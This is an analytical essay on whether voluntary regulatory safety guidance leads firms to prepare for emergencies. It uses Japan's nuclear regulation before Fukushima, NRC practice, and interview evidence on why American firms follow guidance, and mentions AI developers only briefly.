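# Whether non-binding safety guidance produces preparedness

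## What guidance is and what counts as preparedness

Non-binding safety guidance is advice from a regulator or other public body that a firm is not legally required to follow. Regulators often issue it when they can foresee an emergency but have not written a rule for it. Firms in nuclear power, electricity, pipelines, offshore drilling and chemical manufacture have all received such advice, and much of the safety guidance for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is also voluntary. The question is whether firms that receive the advice become ready for the emergency.

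The *Regulatory Guide for Reviewing Seismic Design of Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2006), from Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, is fourteen pages long and almost entirely about ground shaking. It gives formulas and coefficients for earthquakes. For example, designers multiply a standard sideways load by 3.0 for the most important buildings and by 1.0 for ordinary ones. The guide has one sentence on tsunamis, under which a plant's safety functions must survive a wave that "could be postulated appropriately to attack but very scarcely in the operational period". It gives no wave height and no method for finding one. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2013), put its height at more than 14 metres.

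### Advice, rules and design criteria

A binding rule is a law, regulation, order or licence condition whose breach can bring a penalty. The formal boundary is clear in American nuclear regulation. A notice at the front of the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* states that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. A licensee, a firm that needs a regulator's permission to operate, has particular reason to respect that boundary because the regulator can attach conditions to the permission.

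Guidance is everything an agency publishes, other than regulations, about how it plans to use its discretion or interpret the law. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), which draws on 135 interviews, cites estimates that an American agency's guidance runs to 20, 40 or even 200 times the page count of its regulations. Much of the difference is due to procedure, since an agency generally has to publish a draft of a regulation and take comments on it. Guidance requires neither step, so officials can issue and change it quickly. In exchange, they must in principle give a fair hearing to a firm that wants to do things differently. Lawyers agree that a policy statement (how the agency will use its discretion) is not binding, but courts have never fully settled the status of an interpretive rule (how the agency interprets the law).

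A design criterion is a stated, checkable level that equipment or plans must withstand. *Accidents and Transients*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives an example from NRC practice: no operating upset should push the pressure in the reactor vessel above 110 per cent of its design value. An inspector can check a calculation against that figure, whereas an instruction to consider tsunamis sets no level to check against.

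A binding rule can be as imprecise as advice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Seismic and Geologic Siting Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires American plants to withstand tsunamis and other natural hazards, but the clause that states this duty gives no wave height. The height is worked out separately for each site. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California it is 9.8 metres above mean sea level, including storm waves and tides, according to Power Magazine. Japan did something similar after Fukushima. Its new rules obliged TEPCO, the Tokyo utility that ran Fukushima Daiichi, to develop a design tsunami for its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station, and the company arrived at 6.8 metres in front of the water intake and 7.6 metres where the wave runs up the shore. So the regulator need not supply the number. It seems to matter more that someone has to produce one and defend it to a body that can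 reject it.

### Two kinds of guidance

Compliance guidance explains how to meet an existing binding rule, while free-standing guidance recommends precautions where no rule exists. The documents often look alike and usually carry the same disclaimer, but only compliance guidance concerns something a firm is already required to do.

The NRC's regulatory guides are compliance guidance. They describe methods that the agency's staff will accept, but the NRC's *Guidance Regarding Radiation Protection for New Reactors* states that "compliance with regulatory guides is not required". An owner who prefers another method must convince the NRC that it is comparable or better, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages* explains. An owner who commits to a guide as its way of meeting a regulation turns the guide's provisions into requirements. For example, in March 2012 the NRC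 used its powers over licences to request new flood assessments, and then issued its *Guidance for Performing a Tsunami, Surge, or Seiche Hazard Assessment* to describe acceptable methods. Licensees could use a different method, but they still had to respond to the request.

A firm that declines free-standing guidance does not have to do anything equivalent instead. For example, the NRC encouraged American reactor owners to write severe accident guidelines, the instructions for a reactor whose core is already failing, but did not require them to. Only free-standing guidance tests whether advice can produce preparedness by itself, because compliance guidance always accompanies a rule, and the rule may be why firms prepare.

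Some documents fall between guidance and binding rules. Japan's 2006 guide served as a standard for licence reviews, and the NRC's *A comparison of U.S. and Japanese regulatory requirements* (2013) reports Japanese officials as saying that licensees followed such guides "as though they constituted requirements". The guide therefore probably worked much like a rule for earthquakes, but it contained very little on tsunamis for licensees to comply with.

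### The design basis and what lies beyond it

In nuclear power, the boundary between rule and advice has often been the design basis, the set of events that a plant's owner must by rule build it to survive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* tie the related term "design bases" to "specific values or ranges of values" that the designer takes as limits. One standard design-basis event is the complete rupture of the largest pipe that carries reactor coolant. Regulators have often relied on advice for anything worse, which is called beyond design basis.

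The NRC glossary uses "severe accident" only for accidents that damage the reactor core. The term is narrower than "beyond-design-basis accident", which refers to an accident that exceeds the plant's design limits. For example, a wave can exceed the height a plant was designed for without damaging the fuel.

Station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power, from both the outside grid and the plant's own emergency generators. Batteries may still power instruments and some valves. A blackout is dangerous because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and many of the pumps that remove the heat run on alternating current. The United States has had a binding rule on station blackout since 1988, and as a result its plants could cope for four to eight hours, according to the NRC comparison. But the guide that accompanied the rule did not cover floods or earthquakes as causes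 of losing the grid.

Containment venting is the deliberate release of gas from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. When cooling fails, steam and hydrogen build up inside, and operators may have to release some of the gas to keep the structure from leaking or breaking. Venting early relieves the pressure but may put radioactive material into the air. If operators wait, the material stays inside longer, but more hydrogen leaks out and it becomes harder for low-pressure pumps to inject water.

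Probabilistic safety assessment, called probabilistic risk assessment in American sources, models the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and how likely each combination is. In an older style of analysis, analysts ask "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" and, as NRC staff describe it, don't estimate how likely the failure is. The probabilistic model identifies the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause core damage. One such set is the loss of the grid together with the loss of every emergency generator. A broken electric cooling pump is not part of that set, because the pump would already have no power.

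These models can mislead when one event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses the grid once in 20 years and that its generators then fail to start one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a station blackout occurs once in 20,000 years. If a flood that disables both the grid connection and the generators also happens once in 1,000 years, blackouts become about twenty times more frequent. An assessment that covers only breakdowns inside the plant will miss nearly all of that risk.

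### From publication to readiness

Preparedness is the demonstrated ability to cope with the specific emergency that the guidance anticipates. A written plan falls well short of that. A firm has to take several steps to get from published advice to that ability, and an outsider can look for evidence of each.

| Step | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| The firm adopts the advice | A written plan or formal commitment exists |
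| It fixes the scope | The plan names the events, sites and severity that it covers |
| It turns the plan into equipment and training | The equipment is on site and staff have completed the training |
| It keeps these up | Maintenance records, dated revisions, drills held on schedule |
| It has them checked | Inspection findings, and proof that the firm corrected the faults |
| It copes when the event comes | Performance in the event itself |

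A firm has to complete every step to be prepared. If it had a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first five steps, and the chances were independent, it would be ready for the event only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Real chances are surely not independent, since a firm that skimps on maintenance probably skimps on drills. But the calculation shows how readiness can be mediocre even when the rate of adoption is high.

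The measures near the top of the table are the easiest to collect and also the weakest. Hardened vents, which are pipes strong enough to carry gas out of a containment under pressure, are an example. By 2011 every American boiling water reactor with the older Mark I containment had installed one voluntarily, and so had three of the eight units with the Mark II design. A survey that counted equipment would have recorded complete success for the Mark I plants. But the NRC comparison also shows that designs varied from plant to plant: some vents had valves that ran on alternating current, others used direct current or compressed air, and some included disks that burst unaided at a set pressure. A valve that needs alternating current may not work during a long station blackout, which is one of the situations where operators would most want to vent. No binding criterion specified the conditions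 in which a vent had to work, so plants that had all installed one could still have quite different equipment.

Regulators have wavered over checking whether firms carry out voluntary measures. In May 1999 the NRC approved voluntary industry initiatives as a substitute for regulatory action, both where a firm needed the action to meet existing requirements and where it would add substantial protection at a justifiable cost. One commissioner's comments in the NRC voting record called for named responsibilities, deliverables and schedules, and for a way to track and enforce commitments that stood in for rules. Under that approach, firms would still have chosen whether to join an initiative, but would have had less freedom afterwards. The NRC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Voluntary Industry Initiative Program* (2001) ended the programme before it got that far. After Fukushima, NRC staff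 again proposed specifying when the agency may give credit for a voluntary initiative and how much oversight it needs.

### Why the question is hard to test

Case studies are the natural evidence to use, but the published ones are mostly about failures. A commission of inquiry will write hundreds of pages about a plant that flooded, but not about one whose owner read the same advice, moved the generators uphill and had no accident in the next decade. Parrillo describes a similar problem in legal scholarship, which studies guidance mainly through court cases although only "a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of guidance" is likely to reach a court. Disaster reports are good evidence of how advice can fail and at which step, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because they leave out the successes.

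Waiting for more events does not help much, since the contingencies are rare. Power Magazine reports that the owner of Diablo Canyon put the chance of a wave above the plant's design height at about two in a million per year. At that rate, the expected number of such waves at a hundred similar plants over forty years would be 0.008 in total. That is too few to compare outcomes, so researchers have to rely on drills, inspections and equipment counts, despite the weakness of those measures. Cold weather and cyberattacks are more frequent, so the evidence there ought to be better.

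Firms choose whether to follow non-binding guidance, so those that adopt it may already differ from those that don't. If firms that adopt some piece of advice fail in 20 per cent of emergencies and firms that ignore it fail in 40 per cent, the advice may have halved the adopters' failure rate, or the adopters may have been more careful to begin with and would have failed 20 per cent of the time without it. The bias can also run the other way, if firms with poor records sign up to repair their reputations. Researchers have compared participants with non-participants in some industry programmes, but these comparisons are reliable only to the extent that they account for this bias.

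A fair test also compares advice with the rule that officials would actually have written at the time, including its gaps, rather than with an ideal rule. The NRC staff comparison cautions against any suggestion that American regulation would have prevented the Fukushima accident. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required American plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, and the equipment they bought might have helped in a long blackout. But the NRC did not require owners to store that equipment where an extreme flood could not reach it, or to have enough for several reactors at once.

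A fair comparison would therefore start with every firm that received the advice, whether or not anything later went wrong. It would record how ready the firms were before publication and compare them with similar firms that faced the same hazard under a binding rule or with no advice at all. Outsiders would measure readiness, preferably through unannounced drills, and where real events occurred the analyst would adjust for their severity. Such a study is hard to assemble for any of these hazards. The nearest substitute is a case where advice later became law, so that the same firms faced the same hazard under both regimes. American reactors went through such a change in August 2019, when the NRC amended its regulations to make mitigation of beyond-design-basis events a general requirement. But these changes tend to follow a disaster, which frightens firms into action whatever the regulator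 does next, so a before-and-after comparison will usually overstate the rule's effect.

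## Why firms follow advice that does not bind them

American firms often follow guidance that they could lawfully ignore, even when it costs them money. The broadest evidence on their reasons comes from Parrillo, whose 135 interviews cover eight areas of federal regulation, while three earlier interview studies of guidance each covered only one. He held the interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each and without a fixed list of questions. About half of the interviewees worked in industry and a quarter in agencies, and most of the rest came from advocacy groups and unions. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 were former agency officials.

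Parrillo's method has limits. Interviewees referred him to others, and nearly half were experts on just two agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that such interviews can't establish how common a practice is, though he finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience call something widespread. A bigger problem here is that Parrillo asked whether firms follow guidance but did not measure what happened when they did. His eight areas do not include nuclear power, and most of his examples concern routine business such as drug trials and bank lending. The study is therefore good evidence about why firms adopt advice, but little evidence about whether they end up ready for an emergency.

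Firms pay attention to guidance partly because they want to know what the regulator thinks before they invest. In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), Parrillo told a House of Representatives committee that his guess was that most firms in most industries regard guidance as a good thing for this reason. A drug company executive told him that a formal regulation might be better in the abstract, but that he preferred guidance to waiting twenty years. This explains why firms read guidance, but they usually need a further reason to follow it when doing so is expensive. The interviews point to four such reasons: the need for approval, regular inspection, compliance staff inside the firm, and fear of later enforcement.

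### Approval and inspection

A firm that needs an agency's approval has good reason to follow the agency's advice on how to get it. No manufacturer can sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the studies behind an application can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. FDA guidance describes how to design those studies. A company may propose a different design, but a former official told Parrillo the agency often replies that this "will be a review issue". The company then learns whether the design is acceptable only after it has paid for the study. A trade association official said that companies seeking approval follow even draft guidance, with almost no exceptions.

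The pressure to follow non-binding advice grows with the value of the approval, the doubt about getting it, the cost of applying again and the agency's freedom to delay. Delay alone can be enough. Carmakers need the EPA to certify that each new model meets exhaust limits, and a wait of a year or two can let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill renewing its emissions permit faces much less pressure. If it applies on time and in good faith, its old permit stays in force until the EPA decides, so it can keep operating while it argues with the agency.

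An agency has much less influence over a firm once it has granted approval. Pesticide makers follow EPA guidance closely while they wait for the agency to register a product. Most registrations last indefinitely, and although the EPA reviews them every fifteen years, it can cancel one only through a lengthy proceeding. An EPA official said that a manufacturer with a registration can answer a new request with "thanks, we're not interested". Emergency preparedness may suffer from the same problem, because it depends on maintenance and training for decades after a plant opens.

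Regular inspection keeps firms under pressure to follow guidance. American banks are the clearest example. Examiners from one federal agency or another spend several weeks at a typical bank about once a year, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. The rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, so banks follow guidance partly to earn examiners' trust that their mistakes are honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was only guidance.

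Banks will give up a lot of business to keep this goodwill, but there is a limit. One of Parrillo's interviewees, who had worked in consumer finance, thought that a bank would give up a business line worth 10 or 20 million dollars to avoid antagonising its regulator, but might fight for one worth 100 million. The need for goodwill can also lead companies to follow advice on unrelated subjects. Makers of antibiotics for livestock revised their claims about growth promotion after the FDA issued guidance, although the change needed no approval. An observer at a public interest group attributed this partly to their need for FDA approvals elsewhere and their expectation that a binding rule would follow. Several other interviewees thought that companies exaggerate the danger of offending the FDA, but fear of retaliation will influence a company in much the same way whether or not it is justified.

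### Compliance staff and later enforcement

In large firms, the people who read guidance are often not the people who would challenge it. Drug companies have regulatory affairs departments, usually staffed by scientists and engineers, to deal with the FDA. A lawyer who had worked at the FDA said that these staff regard a disagreement with the agency as a failure. Many other industries now employ compliance officers, who write internal policies and check that colleagues follow them. Their numbers grew after 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage compliance programmes. The former Federal Reserve official said that compliance officers in banking tend to copy whatever an agency bulletin lists into the bank's own procedures and don't much care whether it is a rule or advice.

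These employees may also have a personal interest in guidance, since Rubin's review in Jotwell notes that they gain importance within the firm by urging it to comply. Their influence helps preparedness because the firm may adopt a precaution without anyone calculating whether it pays. But a former deputy head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) said that a full-time safety specialist would be rare in a company with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees. In the largest companies, the safety staff may know more than OSHA does, which makes them readier to question its advice.

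The remaining pressure is the fear that an agency will later punish the firm for breaking an underlying law. Guidance is relevant because it indicates what the agency will probably treat as a violation. The pressure depends on the chance of detection, the cost of the proceedings whatever their outcome, the chance of losing and the size of the sanction. An executive at a drug manufacturer told Parrillo that her company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage to the business and compares the result with the benefit of departing from the guidance.

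The inspector general of the federal health department can exclude a hospital or other provider from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and from other federal health programmes. The office excludes between three and four thousand people and firms a year, but it has rarely excluded hospitals. Sacred Heart, a 119-bed hospital in Chicago, closed soon after it was excluded in 2013. A provider that risks exclusion can't safely argue that the guidance misreads the law, because losing might put it out of business.

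Bad publicity adds to the threat in some industries but not in others. Parrillo summarises economists' research on how share prices react to news of misconduct. When a company harms its own customers or investors, its market value usually falls by much more than the eventual penalties and damages, and by about seven times as much in cases of accounting fraud. When the harm falls on outsiders, as pollution usually does, the fall roughly matches the penalties and damages, so publicity adds little. Fear for a company's reputation is therefore probably a weak substitute for enforcement when a chemical plant accident would mainly hurt the neighbours, who are outsiders.

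### Where the pressures are weak

Workplace safety lacks most of these pressures. OSHA has no power of prior approval, and it has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once a century. Its fines are often $3,000 to $5,000 and only occasionally reach $200,000. A former OSHA official with 29 years at the agency said the average construction company or manufacturer follows its guidance "not at all". Other interviewees were less sure, and several said nobody knows. By contrast, federal inspectors visit each mine four times a year, and a former official who had worked at both OSHA and the mine safety agency said mine operators receive guidance all the time as a normal part of business.

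The same former official, Celeste Monforton, also told Parrillo she thought employers would ignore free-standing guidance, meaning OSHA advice on a subject that no rule covers. Where a rule exists, she thought most would try to comply and would use compliance guidance to do so. She had seen no data on this, so it is only an experienced person's impression, but it is what one would expect if employers act because of the rule and use the guidance to learn how to comply.

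A better comparison comes from water pollution, where the same guidance is used for both permits and enforcement. Landowners need a permit to discharge pollutants into "waters of the United States", and the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers have issued guidance on what that phrase covers. Some owners ask the Corps whether they need a permit. Others develop their land without asking and risk a lawsuit from the EPA. A lawyer at an environmental group told Parrillo that for owners who ask, guidance might work about as well as a binding rule. For owners who don't ask, the lack of a rule matters a good deal, because the EPA has to build each case individually and can bring fewer of them. The two groups differ, since the second chose to avoid the regulator, but the guidance is identical for both, so its wording can't explain the difference in its effect.

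### The complaint that guidance binds too much

Most of the legal argument about guidance concerns the opposite worry, that firms have no real choice about following it. In 1992 the legal scholar Robert Anthony accused agencies of deliberately using guidance to impose requirements without the public consultation that a regulation needs. Parrillo agrees that the pressure can be overwhelming but attributes it mainly to the way Congress designed each regulatory scheme. If a scheme includes strong approval powers, he argues, firms will follow an official's advice whether or not the official means to coerce them.

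Agencies could relieve the pressure by granting exceptions, but they often refuse. Competitors protest when one firm gets special treatment, and journalists and members of Congress suspect favouritism. Each exception also brings requests for more. A health official described a belief among colleagues that "saying 'no' to everybody is fair". Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", under which an agency explains every exception in writing and extends it to similar cases. But staff have to investigate each request, and a senior official often has to approve it, so understaffed agencies find it easier to refuse. Officials sometimes refuse because they are convinced their guidance is right, which Parrillo considers the least defensible reason.

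This rigidity helps preparedness when the advice is good, because firms under enough pressure will adopt precautions they would otherwise skip. But they may also adopt any mistakes in the advice. A firm with a better way to cope with a flood may not bother to propose it, and a firm whose regulator's advice barely mentions floods may conclude that it has done enough. This is a risk wherever licensees treat design guides as binding, as they did in Japan.

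### A simple model of the costs

The drug company's calculation can be extended to emergencies, here with illustrative figures. Suppose that a firm can spend 2 million dollars a year on preparation that would prevent all the damage from an emergency, and that the emergency has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. If it happened and the firm had not prepared, the firm would lose 50 million dollars and society as a whole, including the firm, would lose 500 million.

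The firm's expected gain from preparing is 1 per cent of 50 million dollars, or 0.5 million a year. Society's is 1 per cent of 500 million, or 5 million a year. Preparing costs the firm 2 million a year, which is well worth it for society, but with advice alone the firm would lose 1.5 million a year by doing so. A 30 per cent yearly chance of a 5 million dollar penalty for being unprepared would just offset that loss.

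More generally, a firm that cares only about expected cost will prepare if

p × L + q × F ≥ C

where C is the yearly cost of preparation, p is the yearly chance of the emergency, L is the firm's own loss, q is the yearly chance that the regulator catches it unprepared, and F is what that would cost it. F need not be a fine. A delayed approval or an examiner's lost trust counts too, which is how the model takes in the pressures from approval and inspection. Compliance staff fit it less well, because their effect is partly that the firm never does the calculation.

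| Illustrative case | Expected yearly benefit to the firm | Does it cover the 2 million cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone, 50 million at stake | 0.5 million | No |
| Same firm, 30% chance of a 5 million penalty | 2 million | Just |
| Same firm, 10% chance of a delay costing 15 million | 2 million | Just |
| Same firm, 1% chance of a 5 million penalty | 0.55 million | No |
| Advice alone, 300 million at stake | 3 million | Yes |

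The row with a 1 per cent chance of a penalty corresponds to an inspection about once a century, which is about how often OSHA inspects a workplace. At that rate, the penalty would have to be 150 million dollars to close the gap.

The firm with 300 million dollars at stake prepares without prompting if it knows the risk, so guidance can help it only by giving it information. For example, if it believed the yearly chance was 0.5 per cent, it would expect to gain only 1.5 million dollars from preparing and would not prepare. Guidance that corrected the figure to 1 per cent would change its decision. The same correction would not change the decision of the firm with 50 million at stake, which would need a yearly chance of at least 4 per cent.

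### Why rare emergencies are harder

The rarer an event is, the lower the firm's expected loss from it, but the harder that loss is to judge. A manager who holds a post for ten years has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing an event that happens in 1 per cent of years. Over those ten years, the prepared and the unprepared firm will usually have the same safety record, but the unprepared one will have saved 20 million dollars. The manager cannot learn from that experience that the saving was a mistake. If the firm concludes after ten years without an event that the true chance is 0.2 per cent, its estimate of the expected gain from preparing falls from 0.5 million to 0.1 million dollars a year.

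In principle, liability law could give the firm enough reason to prepare without any regulator. If a court would make the firm pay the full 500 million dollars, its expected loss would be 5 million a year and it would prepare. But a firm can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning unable to pay in full what a court finds they owe. Shavell (2005) showed that an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause takes too little care and engages in the dangerous activity too often. The 2005 model is about individuals, though he expected many of its conclusions to hold for firms. In the illustration, a firm with assets of 50 million dollars can lose no more than 50 million, whatever the court awards. It would need assets of at least 200 million for the threat of a lawsuit alone to make preparation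 worthwhile. One remedy Shavell considers is a minimum asset requirement, which would keep out parties too poor to pay for the harm they might do.

This cap on liability is particularly damaging to emergency preparedness, because firms cannot prevent an earthquake or a cold spell, and much of what they can do is limit the harm afterwards. Suppose emergency equipment would cut the damage from 500 million dollars to 200 million. A firm with 50 million in assets goes bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing from the equipment. Mangan and co-authors show that a proportional reduction in liability, which they call the "disappearing defendant" problem, affects incentives differently from a cap. For example, a wealthy firm with a one in ten chance of having to pay would still have some reason to buy the equipment, because its expected bill after the accident would fall from 50 million to 20 million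 dollars.

The cap also explains why the rarest and largest disasters are the hardest to leave to a firm's own judgment. An emergency ten times rarer than the one in the illustration and ten times more destructive would have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance and cause 5 billion dollars of damage. Society's expected loss would still be 5 million dollars a year. But a firm with assets of 50 million dollars would expect to lose only 50,000 dollars a year, a tenth of its earlier expected loss, so it would have almost no private reason to prepare.

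Competition makes the cost of preparation feel larger. If two similar firms each make $10 million a year in profit and one spends $2 million on preparation, it gives up a fifth of its profit to guard against something that probably won't happen for decades. An enforced binding rule puts the same cost on both. An environmental lawyer at a large company told Parrillo that he disliked it when the EPA announced that a requirement was a low enforcement priority, because other companies would stop complying and his insistence on the rules would put his own company at a disadvantage.

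Competitors can sometimes help enforce a standard. Appliance makers buy and test one another's products, and have occasionally reported a rival to the Department of Energy for missing an efficiency standard. But a rival can't test a firm's emergency generators or find out whether its staff could start them in a flood. Unless an inspector checks, an unprepared firm may go undetected until the emergency. By then a penalty is too late to protect anyone, and it may be uncollectable for the same reason as the damages.

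### What this predicts

Guidance should lead to preparedness where a regulator can tie it to an approval the firm needs or to inspections the firm expects, and should usually fail where it stands alone. A firm seeking approval will tend to adopt the advice beforehand and may neglect it afterwards, as pesticide makers do, so lasting readiness probably requires repeated inspection. Inspectors also need to test whether the equipment and staff can do the job, since a firm that expects them to check only for a written plan has reason to produce only the plan.

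The prediction allows for some exceptions. A firm with enough of its own money at stake may act on free-standing advice once it understands the risk, and pressure from other companies, as in the nuclear industry, may partly substitute for regulation. The prediction would be doubtful if many firms with little to lose prepared well on advice alone, or if firms under frequent and competent inspection ignored clear guidance and stayed unprepared. The same test applies to AI developers, depending on which of the four pressures they face.

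## Advice without design criteria: Japan before Fukushima

Japan before 2011 is a useful test of the prediction because licence decisions depended on only some of the safety advice that power companies received. The Nuclear Safety Commission, five commissioners who advised the government, wrote design guides that officials applied when deciding whether a company could build a reactor. In 1992 it also recommended that companies prepare for severe accidents, but left them free to decline. Companies treated the design guides as requirements. They also acted on the 1992 advice, but narrowly, and had largely stopped developing their preparations years before the tsunami reached Fukushima Daiichi.

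### Design guides that worked as rules

*Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that Japan's nuclear statutes and ministerial ordinances were binding but gave no specific safety criteria for power reactors. Those criteria were in the Commission's guides. Its main safety design guide, dating from 1970, contained fifty-nine guidelines that NRC staff judged essentially equivalent to the binding design criteria in American regulations. A company could not get the permit it needed to build a reactor unless the design met the guide. Ministry officials and the Commission each reviewed the application. The permit requirement gave the guides their force, much as the need for drug approval does for FDA guidance.

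Japan's safety guidance had the most force before a plant was built. Japan had no standing procedure for applying new standards to old reactors, so a plant could keep the assumptions of its original permit for decades. When TEPCO applied to build Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, it used a design tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the 1960 Chilean tsunami and the highest on record there. Under the 1970 guide, plants had to withstand the worst natural conditions predicted from past records. The Chilean figure met that requirement and stayed in the permit from then on, as TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) acknowledges.

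The guides could also spread a mistake. Guideline 27 of the design guide required safe shutdown and cooling during a "short-term" loss of all alternating current. Under its official commentary, designers did not have to consider a long loss, because they could expect crews to repair the power line or the emergency supply. A company that treated the guide as binding therefore had official assurance that it did not need measures for a long blackout. Neither the guideline nor the commentary defined "short-term" or "long-term" in hours. TEPCO's emergency procedures assumed that such a blackout would last no more than 30 minutes, although station batteries could extend the coping time to eight hours. In *Proposal Strategy and Policy on Nuclear Safety for No-More Severe Accidents* (2021), the Committee on Prevention of Severe Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants, a group of nuclear scientists and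 engineers, named the commentary as one reason why plants had no measures for a long loss of power.

### The 1992 advice on severe accidents

In May 1992, after long study of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the Commission recommended that reactor owners voluntarily prepare accident management measures. These are the equipment, procedures and training that prevent core damage, or limit its effects, after a plant's normal safety systems have failed. The Commission asked the government to promote the work and to report back on each plant's plan and risk assessment.

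In July 1992 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which licensed power reactors at the time, followed up on the decision with a request to the companies. It asked them to complete probabilistic safety assessments by the end of the 1993 financial year and to identify useful measures, including containment venting and hydrogen control. The assessments were to cover Level 1, which estimates how often the core would be damaged, and Level 2, which also covers how the containment would fail and how much radioactive material would escape.

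The companies and the ministry then agreed on a narrower plan. Hirano (2011), who worked on the measures, describes the changes in *The Circumstances of Severe Accident Measure Implementation and "The Residual Risk"*. The assessments would stop at the failure of the containment. They would cover only internal events (accidents that begin with a breakdown or human error inside the plant), and only while the reactor was running. Companies would study accidents during shutdown at a few representative reactors. The ministry had at first wanted venting and hydrogen control regardless of what the assessments found, but it agreed that whether a plant needed them would depend on the assessments. Earthquakes and other external events became a subject for research.

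There was a reasonable technical case for the agreement. Methods for assessing external events were immature, and Hirano thinks that Japan's plant assessments of the early 1990s compared well with those of other countries. But leaving earthquakes and floods out of the assessments had a serious side effect, because companies used them to decide which measures were worthwhile. The assessments could never show any benefit from a measure that would help only in a flood.

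The programme succeeded if judged by adoption. Companies proposed their measures in March 1994 and reported in May 2002 that they had finished preparing them at existing reactors, about two years later than planned. They submitted risk figures for each plant by March 2004, and the authorities reviewed and accepted the work. TEPCO estimated the yearly chance of containment failure at Fukushima Daiichi's first four reactors at between 1.0 and 1.5 in 100 million, according to Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in the report of an inquiry held ten years after the accident. Those figures also covered only internal events.

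### How official review stopped

For about a decade, government review had been slowly widening the programme. In 1992 the ministry also asked companies to do a periodic safety review of each existing plant about every ten years. These reviews were voluntary, but officials evaluated the results with a committee of outside experts and checked accident-management equipment and operator training on site. After March 2001 the reviews began to include risk assessments for shut-down reactors. Officials and companies had tentatively agreed to add fires the following year and were discussing earthquakes.

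In August 2002 it came out that TEPCO had falsified safety records. The government responded by tightening its regulations and made periodic safety reviews a legal requirement in October 2003. It left out risk assessment because officials did not think the technical knowledge was good enough to support a legal duty. That part of the review remained voluntary, and the regulator stopped evaluating it. Hirano writes that the periodic checks on accident management and the efforts to widen its scope then "practically stopped".

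So a reform meant to strengthen regulation seems to have weakened this part of it. Before 2003 the whole review was voluntary, and officials looked at all of it. Afterwards they evaluated only the parts the law covered, so companies lost their main outside reason to improve the rest.

The legal change may not have been the only cause. TEPCO says it made no further improvements after 2002 because its managers thought that the existing measures were sufficient and that its plants compared well with foreign ones on the risk of core damage. It also says that a reorganisation after the scandal abolished the function that had overseen reactor safety within the station. But TEPCO's internal troubles can't explain why other companies made no further improvements either. When the government reviewed the measures for Chugoku Electric's new reactor at Shimane in 2010, they were basically those of 1994.

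The industry's trade body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, also strongly opposed making accident management a legal requirement. According to TEPCO, the federation feared that the regulator would demand disproportionately expensive measures. It also worried about the effect on a lawsuit seeking to cancel the Ikata plant's permit. If the companies conceded that they needed new safety measures, the plaintiffs could argue that the existing plants were unsafe. This fear also discouraged the companies from taking precautions voluntarily.

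### Why an external event defeated the measures

The measures for a station blackout were repairing a failed emergency generator or taking power from the neighbouring reactor. Both make sense when one generator breaks down. Companies also arranged to inject water with fire pumps and, at some plants including TEPCO's, to vent the containment, as many American owners had done voluntarily. All this equipment was on site, where a large external event could reach it. NRC staff noted that the procedures generally assumed instruments, lighting and power would still work.

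On 11 March 2011 the earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency generators started as designed. The tsunami then flooded the seawater pumps, most of the generators, and the switchgear and batteries in the basements of the turbine buildings. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating current at about the same time, so none of them had power to lend. The crews could not quickly repair so much flooded equipment. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their direct current, which left the operators unable to read the state of the reactors. The cores of Units 1 to 3 melted. (Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor.)

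Power sharing did work at Units 5 and 6, where one air-cooled generator and its switchgear survived. The generator supplied both reactors, and the operators shut them down safely. TEPCO engineers had considered a power connection between these units and Units 1 to 4. The company gave it low priority because it would matter only in a rare event, and the engineers had trouble getting money for it. Even with the connection, flooded switchgear might have kept the power from reaching the pumps.

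TEPCO had warnings that one event could disable several safeguards. In December 1999 a flood broke through the defences of the Blayais plant in France and caused a loss of power. TEPCO studied why the French flood wall had failed and concluded that Japanese plants had used suitably severe assumptions. It did not ask what would happen if a flood got in. In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power and then its emergency generators. The Japanese regulators told TEPCO to look into the case. TEPCO replied that good maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely. The regulators had no standard against which to reject this answer, and they accepted it.

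After an earthquake damaged TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, companies voluntarily built earthquake-resistant emergency buildings and bought fire engines. These were of some use in 2011, according to the Government of Japan's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2012). But some plants still had no such building, because the government had left the decision to each company. The companies that did prepare were responding to damage the industry had already suffered, and people accept a lesson from past damage more readily than a forecast.

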